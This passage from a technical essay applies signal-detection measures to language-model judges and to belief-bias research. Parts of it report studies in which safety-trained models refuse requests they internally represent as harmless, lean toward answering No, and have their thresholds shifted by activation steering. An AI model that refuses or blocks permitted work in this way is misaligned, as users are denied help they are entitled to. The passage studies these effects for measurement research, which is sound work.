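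A single d′ is therefore misleading when the slope is far from 1 and the conditions being compared have different thresholds, as they do when a judge's threshold depends on the topic. With a slope below 1, d′ is too high at strict thresholds and too low at lax ones. If the judge in the table flagged only passages it rated 5 on neutral topics but flagged those rated 2 or higher on sensitive topics, its d′ would fall by nearly half with no change in how well it ranks the passages.

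Unequal widths can arise from mixing easy and hard items. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two kinds of logically valid argument, one easy to recognise and one hard. The easy arguments have a mean 3 standard deviations above the mean for invalid arguments, the hard ones have a mean 1 above it, and all three curves have the same width. If a researcher pools the valid arguments and fits a single bell curve, its estimated mean is 1.88 and its width 1.32, compared with a width of 1 for the invalid arguments.

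Psychologists regard this as a distortion because they want to measure the noise within a person. For a language model judge, the slope, like d′, depends on both the judge and the test set. Adding some glaring errors to a set of subtle ones could lower the slope even if the judge stayed the same.

### The trap of subtracting false alarms from hits

Researchers often measure ability by H − FA. This difference can change with a judge's threshold even when its ability stays the same, although subtracting FA seems to correct the hit rate for a general readiness to say "present". The judge in the two-topic example has a d′ of 2 on every topic, with thresholds of +0.5 on neutral topics and −1.0 on sensitive ones. Its H − FA is .69 − .07 = .62 on the neutral topics and .98 − .50 = .48 on the sensitive ones. That is a drop of almost a quarter, although the judge's AUC is .92 on both.

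H − FA assumes a straight ROC, because all pairs of rates with the same H − FA lie on a line of slope 1. Bell-shaped evidence distributions produce a curve that bends toward the corners, so any shift in the criterion away from the midpoint lowers H − FA and looks like a loss of ability. With a d′ of 2, H − FA is .68 at a c of 0, .48 at a c of −1 and .16 at a c of −2.

H − FA is the correct measure of discrimination for one kind of judge. Suppose a judge recognises a text's true status with probability D and otherwise guesses "error" with probability g. Then H = D + (1 − D)g and FA = (1 − D)g, so H − FA = D whatever the value of g. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether the judge's evidence comes in degrees or is all-or-nothing.

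Balanced accuracy has the same weakness, because it equals (1 + H − FA)/2. It is .81 on the neutral topics and .74 on the sensitive ones. An AUC computed from yes-or-no verdicts gives the same two numbers, because the ROC curve is then a single point joined to the corners, and the area under it equals balanced accuracy. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking language models' reasoning, leaves such AUCs out of its main results because the many ties in the verdicts discard most of the ranking information.

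Trippas and colleagues point out that collecting more data only reinforces the wrong conclusion. With 100 texts in each combination of topic and property, the false difference of .15 is about two standard errors, and with 500 it is about four and a half.

### The belief-bias dispute

Psychologists who study reasoning argued over this problem for years. It doesn't follow from "all flowers have petals" and "all roses have petals" that all roses are flowers, but many people accept the argument because they know the conclusion is true. This tendency is called belief bias. In the standard experiment, participants judge whether arguments are logically valid, and both the valid and the invalid arguments include some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. In a test of language model judges, validity corresponds to the property being judged and believability to the topic.

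In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted 92% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 92% of invalid ones. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. H − FA was therefore 0 for believable conclusions and .38 for unbelievable ones. Researchers concluded that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe, and for about three decades they built theories to explain why. One theory held that people accept a believable conclusion uncritically and examine an argument only when its conclusion seems wrong.

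Switching to d′ would not have shown whether belief affected reasoning or only the threshold, because d′ assumes that the z-ROC has a slope of 1, and four acceptance rates are too few to test that. These rates give a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones, which also looks like a large difference in reasoning. But if the slope were .54, both pairs of rates would lie on the same line, and belief would have moved only the threshold.

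In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings from people judging whether arguments were valid. The ROCs were curved, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on a single curve. The researchers concluded that belief had changed people's readiness to say "valid" but not their ability to recognise validity. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the yes-or-no rates from one of the experiments.

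| Conclusion | H | FA | H − FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | .86 | .61 | .25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | .68 | .32 | .36 | 0.94 | 0 |

The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − FA) is almost a third lower for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones. The gap is smaller when measured by d′, and if the z-ROC slope were .82, there would be no gap in d_a, which would be .93 for both types of conclusion.

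Rotello and Heit found a related mistake in brain-imaging studies. These studies compared accuracy on "congruent" arguments, where belief and logic point to the same answer, with accuracy on "incongruent" ones, where they conflict. In the data above, accuracy is 77% on congruent arguments and 54% on incongruent ones. This gap equals half the difference between H + FA for believable conclusions and H + FA for unbelievable ones, so it measures how much more often people say "valid" to believable conclusions. Researchers had instead attributed such gaps to a conflict between two systems of reasoning.

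The same comparison would mislead in a test of judges. The two-topic judge is about 95% accurate on the congruent texts, which are faulty texts on sensitive topics and sound texts on neutral topics. Its accuracy is about 60% on sound texts about sensitive topics and faulty texts about neutral ones. The judge discriminates equally well on both topics, and the gap in accuracy comes entirely from its thresholds.

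Klauer and Kellen replied to Dube and colleagues in 2011. After reanalysing old and new data, they argued that the ROC is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most belief-bias experiments. They also argued that the older data were better fitted by a model in which people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess, and that belief bias was more than response bias. A curved ROC from ratings does not rule out such a model, because people who have detected that an argument is valid may still spread their answers over several confidence levels, and this can bend the curve. Dube and colleagues kept their interpretation.

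Later studies mostly support the shift in threshold, though not every detail of the 2010 analysis. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) reported two experiments with confidence ratings, in which believability changed the threshold but not discrimination. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* examined "if–then" arguments, such as ones about oil and petrol prices. Belief again seemed to affect only the threshold, but the ROC was almost perfectly straight, even though it came from ratings. The shape of the ROC in one task may therefore not carry over to a similar task.

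Trippas and colleagues combined 22 rating studies with 993 participants in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. The average d_a was .62 for believable conclusions and .67 for unbelievable ones, with almost completely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The evidence curves for valid and invalid arguments were also about equally wide. When they pooled the participants in each study, as earlier analyses had done, the curve for valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions appeared 21% wider than the curve for invalid ones. They conclude that pooling created the unequal widths, and that d′ from yes-or-no answers is adequate for this task if the analysis allows for differences between people, arguments and studies. A forced-choice experiment also supported equal widths.

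The average also hid a difference between people. In one study, 111 participants had solved at least one of three trick questions that test whether people think past an intuitive answer. Their d′ was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and .91 for believable ones, so belief did affect their reasoning. The 71 who solved none had d′ values of .49 and .55, respectively. Averaging over several language models could hide opposite effects in the same way.

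### Three models answering trivia questions

Cacioli tested three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on answering trivia questions rather than judging texts. Each model answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures. The evidence was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer. Correct answers correspond to texts with the property, and wrong answers to texts without it. Cacioli divided the log-probabilities into 20 bins and used the bin edges as thresholds. A high AUC here means that a model gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

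At a temperature of 1, the results for the larger of the two question sets were as follows.

| Model | AUC | d_a | c | z-ROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | .836 | 1.45 | −1.92 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | .773 | 1.39 | −2.40 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | .713 | 1.97 | −2.69 | 0.57 |

The base model was trained only to continue text, while the instruct models were also trained to follow instructions. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, with a reported range of 0.52 to 0.84. Cacioli suggests that the models know some correct answers very well and others only barely, so the evidence for correct answers varies more than the evidence for incorrect ones. The easy and hard arguments above are the same kind of mixture.

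Cacioli concludes from d_a that Mistral discriminates better than the instruct version of Llama-3, and that instruction tuning mainly moved Llama-3's threshold. The AUC values contradict both conclusions. Mistral has the lowest AUC of the three models, and Llama-3's AUC is lower after instruction tuning, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. If the evidence followed bell curves, Mistral's AUC of .713 would imply a d_a of about 0.8, but its d_a in the table is 1.97.

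The AUC is probably a better guide than d_a. It hardly changed when Cacioli redrew the bins to hold equal numbers of answers, while Mistral's d_a fell from a range of 1.68–2.15 to one of 1.45–1.59. The paper's d_a formula also multiplies z(H) by s, which is correct only if s is the inverse of the ratio the paper defines. These data don't establish that the claim about instruction tuning extends to safety training, though developers often combine the two.

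Raising the temperature changed both c and the AUC. Cacioli's main prediction was that it would change only c, much as offering people different rewards moves their thresholds. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2, the AUC increased by .07 to .15 in every combination of model and question set, and c moved toward zero. The increase in AUC did not come from greater knowledge, since the base model's accuracy on the larger question set fell from 59.2% to 33.6% while its AUC rose from .751 to .857. At high temperatures, models choose unlikely words more often, and many of the resulting errors probably have such low probabilities that they are easy to separate from correct answers.

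An experimenter therefore can't trace out an ROC by varying the temperature as though that moved only the threshold. The effect may be smaller for a judge, because a higher temperature doesn't change the text being judged, but it can change any reasoning the judge writes before its verdict.

d_a also depends heavily on the items. When Cacioli compared reference answers with the models' own wrong answers, d_a was usually about 0, because the models assigned as much probability to their own errors as to correct answers in someone else's wording. With randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. Probability reflects fluency as well as truth, and a judge's ratings may do the same. Discrimination also varied by subject, with Mistral's d_a ranging from 1.43 in science and technology to 2.34 in its best subject, so two topics can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to sensitivity.

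The automatic marking also marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong, according to a human check, often because the answer was wordy or the list of accepted answers was incomplete. Cacioli argues that these errors lower all the estimates alike, so comparisons still hold. That is plausible when comparing one model at different temperatures, but less so when comparing different models, if some are wordier than others.

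### Getting graded answers from a judge

Judges often use only a few of the ratings on a scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which produced many ties, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for the same response. If a judge uses only 4 and 5, a five-point scale has just one usable threshold, and the AUC has the same flaw as H − FA. This is a particular problem if ratings bunch together on sensitive topics and spread out on neutral ones, because the extra ties will lower the AUC on the sensitive topics even if the underlying evidence is equally good.

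A wider scale may help, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that the best range of scores varied with the combination of judge and data set. Scoring errors also depend on the property being judged. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, and the average error exceeded half a point in 97% of the judge designs for toxicity and in 3% for sentiment. Such errors don't necessarily lower an AUC, since a judge can score every text too high and still rank them correctly, but they do affect where the threshold falls.

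A model's probabilities provide a finer scale. Before choosing each word or part of a word (a token), a language model assigns a probability to every possible token. *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes", such as "Yes" and "YES", and does the same for "no":

p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)]

Every distinct value of p(yes) can serve as a threshold, so even a yes-or-no question can yield a detailed ROC curve. But p(yes) is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no", so it can be high even when the judge is unlikely to give either answer. If a safety-trained judge gives "yes" a probability of .03 and "no" .01, and most of the rest goes to the opening of a refusal, p(yes) is .75. This looks like a fairly confident verdict, although the judge would almost certainly have declined to answer. It therefore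 helps to record the total probability of "yes" and "no" as well.

Ratings can be refined in a similar way by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. Suppose a judge gives a score of 4 a probability of .6 for each of two texts, but puts the remaining .4 on 5 for one text and on 3 for the other. The most likely scores tie at 4, while the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows mathematically that an average can preserve differences that a single score loses. It can still miss some, since a judge split evenly between 3 and 5 gets the same average as one certain of 4. Liu and colleagues found that scores based on the probabilities usually did better than single scores.

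Written reasoning can remove much of this advantage. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges often concentrate their probability on one score after reasoning step by step, so the average is close to the most likely score. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge produces the final token. Asking for the score without reasoning spread out the probabilities and often improved the judgments. However, if users will rely on a judge that reasons first, a test without reasoning measures a somewhat different judge. An experimenter can instead have the judge reason afresh 20 times about each text and use the share of "error" verdicts as the rating. This is slower and gives at most 20 thresholds, and the result depends on the temperature.

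Companies that offer models online may also restrict access to the probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* examines one commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. If no form of "no" is among them, p(yes) is exactly 1, so all such texts are tied. A judge with a low threshold on sensitive topics would produce more of these ties on those topics, which could again look like a loss of discrimination. If a service returns no probabilities, experimenters have to use ratings or repeated verdicts.

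Finer scales don't help much when the test is too easy. A judge with a hit rate of .98 and a false-alarm rate of .02 has a d′ of 4.11, while one with rates of .99 and .01 has a d′ of 4.65, though they differ by only two errors in 200 texts. The AUC barely distinguishes them, since both score above .998 under the equal-variance model. Cacioli's models had this problem on a multiple-choice version of the trivia test, where one answered 97.5% of questions correctly. Cacioli recommends making the wrong options harder to reject, so that accuracy falls to between 70% and 85%. A test for judges of factual errors can do the same by using subtler errors and making them about equally subtle on each topic.

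## Does a shift in c show reluctance, or a topic counted as evidence?

A shift in c shows that a judge says "present" more readily on one topic than on another. It can't show whether the judge is reluctant or counts the topic as evidence, because the verdicts are the same in both cases. Take the two-topic judge again, with a d′ of 2 on every topic, a c of +0.5 on neutral topics and a c of −1.0 on sensitive ones. It may be reluctant to clear a passage about a virus, and so flag it on weaker evidence than it would need elsewhere. Or it may count the subject itself as evidence of an error, so that every passage about a virus looks more faulty, and then apply its usual threshold.

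To see why, let sound passages on neutral topics have a mean evidence of 0 and faulty ones a mean of d′, with the threshold at t. Suppose a sensitive topic adds δ to the evidence from every passage and lowers the threshold by γ. On that topic,

FA = Φ(δ + γ − t)

H = Φ(d′ + δ + γ − t)

c falls by δ + γ and d′ doesn't change, so the results only determine the sum, which is 1.5 for this judge. δ could be 0, 1.5, or 2 if a stricter threshold offsets 0.5 of the topic's effect. Testing more passages would only measure the sum more precisely.

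Ratings can't separate these two explanations either. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and the chance that a rating passes one of them depends on δ, the constant the topic adds to the evidence, plus the distance that threshold moved down. If the four sums differ, the topic did more than add a constant to the evidence. But we could still add 0.5 to δ and subtract 0.5 from every threshold's movement without changing the predicted ratings.

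Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, make this argument about human vision. They use the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward than when they point inward. Suppose people judge whether a line is long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Their impressions of length vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and they answer "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6 cm. If outward tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer, the hit rate is .93 and the false-alarm rate is .43. Someone who does not experience the illusion but lowers the threshold to 5.2 cm has the same rates, so d′ is 1.67 and c is −0.67 in both cases.

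The two cases match only because the tails add the same length to both lines. If the tails instead stretched each line by 13%, the long line would gain more than the short one, and d′ would rise to 1.88. A topic that amplified the evidence would likewise change d′.

Others had made this point about visual illusions in 1990 and false memories in 2000, but researchers kept reading a shift in c as a change in how people decide. For example, people more often report that two moving objects on a screen bounced off each other if a sound plays when the objects meet. A 2012 study found that the sound changed c but not d′, and concluded that it affected people's decisions, not what they saw. Witt and colleagues reply that the result fits either explanation. In another illusion they discuss, two beeps make one flash look like two. They calculated from published accuracy scores that d′ was similar with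 one beep and with two (.83 and .73), while c differed greatly. Yet other kinds of experiment have shown convincingly that people do see the extra flash. *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in recognition memory, where a modeller can attribute an effect of context either to the memory evidence or to the response rule.

The shooter experiments have this problem too. Players had a lower c for Black men, which could mean that they needed less evidence of a gun to shoot, or that a phone looked more like a gun in a Black man's hand.

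Witt and colleagues allow one exception. If some trials contain no stimulus, a perceptual bias can act only on the trials that do, so it changes d′. This exception doesn't help in a test of judges, because the topic is present in sound passages about a virus as well as flawed ones.

The difference matters little to someone who uses only yes-or-no verdicts, because moving the cut-off by 1.5 on sensitive topics has the same effect in both cases. It matters more when a judge compares texts on different topics, such as when deciding which of two replies a model in training should imitate. In that comparison, δ would count against the sensitive text, while γ might not affect the result.

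One way to separate the two explanations is to change the evidence while keeping the task the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes this for language models that accept or reject other models' work. It hypothesizes that longer records of how the work was done make these models more likely to reject correct work, and that much of this shift occurs because they can't tell which option each excerpt describes. If so, labelling each excerpt with its option should reduce false rejections. This approach is harder to apply to a sensitive topic, because an experimenter can't remove the topic from a passage about, for example, a virus.

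### Asking the judge to compare two texts

In forced choice, the judge sees two texts and says which one has the property. If both are on the same topic, δ raises the evidence from both equally, and there is no yes-or-no threshold for γ to move. The judge picks the text with more evidence, so its chance of being right equals its AUC. With a d′ of 2, that is 92% on every topic. Forced choice is therefore a good test for a judge that flags everything on some topic. Out of 25 pairs, a judge with a d′ of 2 should get about 23 right, and a judge with no discrimination should get 12 or 13.

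Separating δ from γ requires two texts on different topics. If the judge compares the raw evidence, it picks a sound text on a sensitive topic over a faulty text on a neutral topic with probability Φ((δ − d′)/√2). The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent pieces of evidence. The table gives the predictions for a judge with a d′ of 2 and a total shift of 1.5.

| Pair, and the text the judge picks as faulty | δ = 0, γ = 1.5 | δ = 0.75, γ = 0.75 | δ = 1.5, γ = 0 |
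|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty and sound, same topic: picks the faulty one | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Sound sensitive and faulty neutral: picks the sensitive one | 8% | 19% | 36% |
| Sound sensitive and sound neutral: picks the sensitive one | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| Faulty sensitive and sound neutral: picks the sensitive one | 92% | 97% | 99% |

All three versions of the judge have the same H and FA on each topic, but a hundred pairs of a sound sensitive text and a faulty neutral one would usually be enough to distinguish 8% from 36%. The experimenter can also calculate δ and γ from the results. If the judge picks the sensitive text in a share p of these pairs, δ = d′ + √2 × z(p), and γ is the rest of the shift in c. Pairs of two sound texts show the largest difference, but the experimenter then has to ask which text is more likely to contain an error, since neither does.

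All of this assumes that the judge compares raw evidence, but it could instead decide on each text separately, pick the one it would flag, and guess when it would flag both or neither. With a δ of 0 and a γ of 1.5, it would flag half of the sound sensitive texts and 69% of the faulty neutral ones. It would then pick the sound sensitive text 40% of the time, even though the topic adds nothing to its evidence. Written reasoning makes this more likely, because a judge often discusses each text in turn before comparing them.

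Same-topic pairs can expose a judge that decides on each text separately and guesses when the verdicts match, because it is right only as often as its balanced accuracy, which is 81% on neutral topics and 74% on sensitive ones, well below 92%. But a judge that measures how far each text lies beyond the threshold for its own topic and compares those distances is right in 92% of same-topic pairs, so these pairs can't expose it. In mixed pairs, it picks the sound sensitive text 36% of the time, however the shift divides between δ and γ. A mixed-pair result near 36% is therefore ambiguous. A result near 8% is better evidence that δ is small, unless seeing the two topics side by side leads the judge to adjust for them.

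Judges may also favour the text in the first or second position. Suppose the first position adds one unit of evidence for a judge with a d′ of 2. The judge is right 98% of the time when the faulty text comes first and 76% when it comes second. The average, 87%, corresponds to a d′ of only 1.6. Adding the z-scores for the two orders and dividing by √2 gives the correct value of 2. Position matters even more in mixed pairs, because a bias toward the first position would be indistinguishable from δ if the sensitive text always came first.

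In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used forced choice to avoid a bias toward "yes" that they had noticed when asking models about single sentences. Models chose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differed in one feature. The researchers presented each pair once in each order and once in a random order, then averaged the results. On difficult English pairs, GPT-4o was right 75.8% of the time when its prompt explained an irrelevant grammatical rule, and 90.2% when it explained a relevant one. A greater readiness to say "yes" can't explain the improvement, since the only possible answers were A and B.

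Matched pairs like these are also easier to judge than pairs of unrelated texts. If half of the variance in evidence comes from features the two texts share, that half cancels in the comparison, and a judge with a d′ of 2 on single texts answers correctly 98% of the time. The formula for δ needs the d′ from single texts, so forced-choice results from matched pairs shouldn't go straight into it.

### Reversing the question

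A judge may prefer the word "yes" or the word "no". If this preference is the same on every topic, it cancels out when we compare c between topics. But it might vary by topic. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so a safety-trained model could lean toward "no" on sensitive topics, whatever the question.

Reversing the question separates this from topic aversion. "Is this advice harmful?" and "Is this advice acceptable?" call for opposite words, while a judge with an aversion to the topic gives the unfavourable verdict in both cases. Suppose a sensitive topic moves a judge 0.3 toward the unfavourable verdict and 0.6 toward the word "no". If c always refers to the unfavourable verdict, the results are:

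| Question | Unfavourable answer | Shift in c on the sensitive topic |
|---|---|---|
| Is this advice harmful? | Yes | −0.3 + 0.6 = +0.3 |
| Is this advice acceptable? | No | −0.3 − 0.6 = −0.9 |

If we asked only the first question, we would conclude that the judge is lenient on the topic, and if we asked only the second, that it is very harsh. The aversion is the average of the two shifts, −0.3, and the preference for "no" is half their difference, 0.6.

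The reversed question has to mean the opposite of the original, which is hard to arrange. Advice can be unacceptable because it is useless, without being harmful, so "acceptable" is not the opposite of "harmful". Negation can also confuse a model. In *Represented but misread*, several models without post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) judged the truth of negated statements poorly, although a simple classifier could determine the truth almost perfectly from their internal activations. Post-training corrected these answers. An experimenter should therefore check that d′ is about the same under both wordings before comparing c.

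Even a clean reversal doesn't distinguish δ from γ, because a judge will answer "yes" to "harmful" and "no" to "acceptable" whether it estimates more harm in a sensitive text or applies a lower threshold for harm on that topic.

### Evidence computed by rule

The largest test of reversed wording comes from a study of a different kind of decision, whether to act. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built FLIPACT, a test in which a model reads about a physical situation and a tool, then judges whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule determines both the right answer and the strength of the evidence for it.

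The rule counts how many steps a situation is from normal (v) and how many steps the tool moves it, and in which direction (m). The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to normal it leaves things:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is Yes if ΔU is above 0. For example, a humidifier that adds 2 steps of moisture brings a very dry room from −2 to 0, so ΔU is 2 − 0 = +2. Some of the questions come in groups of four, which the researchers call quads, with two tools and two states.

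| | Very dry room | Dangerously wet room |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (adds 2) | Yes, +2 | No, −2 |
| Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) | No, −3 | Yes, +3 |

In this crossed design, each tool and each room appears once with each answer. The full set has 1,880 questions, with equal numbers of Yes and No answers for every situation. A classifier that used only the wording had an AUC of .498, no better than chance. Language models annotated what each tool does, so some answers may be wrong. However, the main results held when the researchers altered the annotations until a quarter of the answers changed.

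For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of Yes answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which equals one half at x = 0. The slope a measures discrimination, and τ is the level of evidence at which the curve equals one half. A model with τ above 0 says Yes less often than the rule warrants, and the researchers call such a model conservative.

The study tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the smaller ones discriminated too poorly for τ to be informative. Among the models that answered without written reasoning, 21 had a well-determined τ, and 18 of these were conservative. The median Yes rate was 47% for helpful actions and 15% for harmful ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about +0.6. Models also answered Yes for 40% of actions that overshot slightly and left things no better. Their answers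 seem to have depended on whether a tool pushed in the right direction, but not on how much it helped.

The sign of τ is more reliable than its size. Nine of the 21 models answered Yes less than half the time at every level of evidence, so their τ values are extrapolated. τ is also almost exactly proportional to c/d′, so a model that discriminates poorly gets a large τ even if its c is modest. τ also did not indicate a general reluctance to act. Across 18 models, its correlation with c was near zero on two other tests of when to act, weak on a third, and .51 on a fourth, though the .51 depended on three models. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10.

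Dong and colleagues then asked 16 of the models three reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. They split τ into τ_d, which stays the same when the question is reversed, and b, a preference for the word "No". The original τ is τ_d + b, and the reversed one is τ_d − b. Five of the models show that the same conservatism can arise from different combinations of τ_d and b. Values beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the evidence, so only their sign is informative.

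| Model | τ, original question | τ_d | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

GLM-4-32B, Qwen3-14B and gemma-2-27b had nearly the same τ on the original question. But GLM-4-32B mostly answered No whatever the question, while gemma-2-27b was biased against endorsing the tool under either wording. A preference for answering No explained the conservatism of four of the 16 models: GLM-4-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5. The other 12 still had a positive τ_d. The evidence is firmest for seven of them, which stayed conservative under all three reversed questions. The remaining five had mixed results or gave answers too erratic for a usable fit.

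The researchers also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true, so it can't be biased toward a particular answer word. JEV was conservative too, with a τ of +1.35. On a benchmark about calling software tools, its c was −1.15 when it judged a single statement and +0.02 when it could also choose to ask a question or decline. c therefore depends on which answers the judge can give.

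FLIPACT's outside scale gives every model the same zero point, which c alone doesn't provide, but it still can't separate δ from γ. A model that underrates the benefit of every tool and a model that requires more benefit before it answers Yes will both have a positive τ_d. The questions are about household and workshop tools, so the results show that such biases are common but provide no evidence about sensitive topics.

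### Moving the criterion on purpose

If the threshold and discrimination are separate in a model, one should be able to change without the other. Dong and colleagues first tested this with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. They took the pattern from the difference between the activations that preceded the model's own Yes and No answers. On the software-tool benchmark, steering moved c toward acting in all five models in the main test. In gemma-2-9b, c went from +0.78 to +0.59, and in a Mistral model from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy changed by at most four points. However, they considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, which partly guaranteed that d′ would stay stable. In a wider set of 16 models, c shifted significantly in 11, and only four models passed all the further checks, which included comparison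 with random patterns of the same strength.

They then trained each of four models to copy the answers of its own steered version, using distillation to make the change part of the model. On questions held out from this training, τ fell from +2.33 to −2.11 in Qwen3-8B and from +1.88 to +0.86 in Qwen3.5-9B. The slope a did not change significantly in any of the four models. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.12 in two of them, but the data for the other two were too noisy. The results on other benchmarks are more convincing, because the AUC stayed within .02 of its original value in every model on all five benchmarks where they could compute it.

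Qwen3-8B shows why they needed the AUC. On one benchmark, its d′ rose by 0.72 after distillation while its AUC fell by .01. The two evidence curves had unequal widths there, so a large shift in the threshold changed d′.

Comparing the same model's answers to paired questions works like a forced-choice test within a topic. Each of 354 held-out pairs asked about one tool in two states, one where it helps and one where it does harm. The helpful state had the higher odds of Yes in 69% of pairs before distillation and in 68–69% afterwards, although the odds of Yes rose for every question. Before distillation, the model answered No to both questions in 189 pairs. Afterwards, it told the two states apart in 50 of those pairs and answered Yes to both questions in 98.

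Most of the shift was a preference for the word "Yes". After distillation, Qwen3-8B endorsed the tool 30 percentage points more often under the original wording, but 11 points less often under the reversed wordings. Some of the effect carried over to two benchmarks without Yes-or-No answers. It was small there, though larger than in models trained only to say Yes more often. On the software-tool benchmark, c moved by 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.55 to 1.97 on a benchmark with Yes-or-No answers.

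Training on the correct answers instead raised a in all four models and brought τ close to zero, but the improvement in discrimination didn't reliably carry over to other benchmarks.

### Looking for the evidence inside the model

Witt and colleagues suggest brain imaging as one way to tell whether a bias lies in perception or in the response. With an open language model, researchers can record every internal activation. If the activations for sound texts on a sensitive topic resemble those for faulty texts before the model forms its answer, that favours δ. If they resemble those for other sound texts and the model still judges the texts faulty, that favours γ.

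The closest evidence concerns refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at two points in a prompt: the end of the user's instruction and the end of the formatting that follows it. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and harmless requests that the model went on to refuse lay closer to other harmless requests than to harmful ones. At the end of the formatting, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse, and the same requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones. In these cases the model seems to have represented the request as harmless and refused it anyway, which looks more like γ than δ.

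Grouping alone can't prove this, because the later activations might reflect a second, mistaken assessment of harm. So the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. As with a reversed question, a model that detects harm should give the agreeable-sounding answer. Steering a harmless request toward the harmful group changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it toward refusal generally left the answer at "No". This result depends partly on the fixed answers. One of the researchers said in an online discussion of the work that without them, the steered model sometimes ignored the question and declined to reply.

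Zhao and colleagues also found that the direction for harmfulness varied more between kinds of harm than the direction for refusal did. A general tendency to refuse could therefore spread across topics even if the model's assessments of harm were specific to each kind of harm.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The signal that distinguished harmful from harmless requests was strongest in an early-middle layer, where the two groups differed by at most 0.95 standard deviations. The internal change that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that signal. This helps explain how the model could detect harm in several languages but refuse unevenly across them.

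A judge can also misuse its evidence in a way that neither δ nor γ describes. *Represented but misread* examined judgments of whether German texts were AI-written. Simple classifiers could separate the two kinds of text using the models' activations, but the models' own answers often ranked them in the wrong order. In pilot tests, the confidence ratings of one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC between .20 and .34 on chat messages. Neither a topic that shifts all the evidence equally nor a change in threshold can push an AUC below .5, so the model must have been using some of the evidence backwards.

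The internal signal for harmfulness may also measure more than harmfulness. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound dangerous. A probe that responds to words like "kill" may be detecting the topic, in which case its measurement already includes δ. The two findings may be compatible. Zhao and colleagues found information about refusal at the end of the prompt, and Wang and colleagues mostly read the activations at its last token, so their probes may have picked up the coming refusal as well as any harm. But Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction is the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless instruction, and that difference will include topic unless the two sets cover the same topics.

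These studies make it plausible that a safety-trained model can respond unfavourably to something it represents as harmless. But like the over-refusal experiments, they concern refusals rather than verdicts on someone else's text. To test judges, researchers would need to use matched pairs to find the direction for the property being judged, then check where sound texts on sensitive topics fall along it.

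## What moves the threshold in language models, and what moves discrimination?

Prompts and accompanying text readily move a language model's threshold, while discrimination depends more on which model is used and how its developers trained it. Several experiments have measured both threshold (c) and discrimination (d′) while changing the instructions or the text around a fixed set of items. The evidence that c shifted is convincing, but the evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker, because the models in some experiments made almost no errors of one kind.

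### Changing the system prompt

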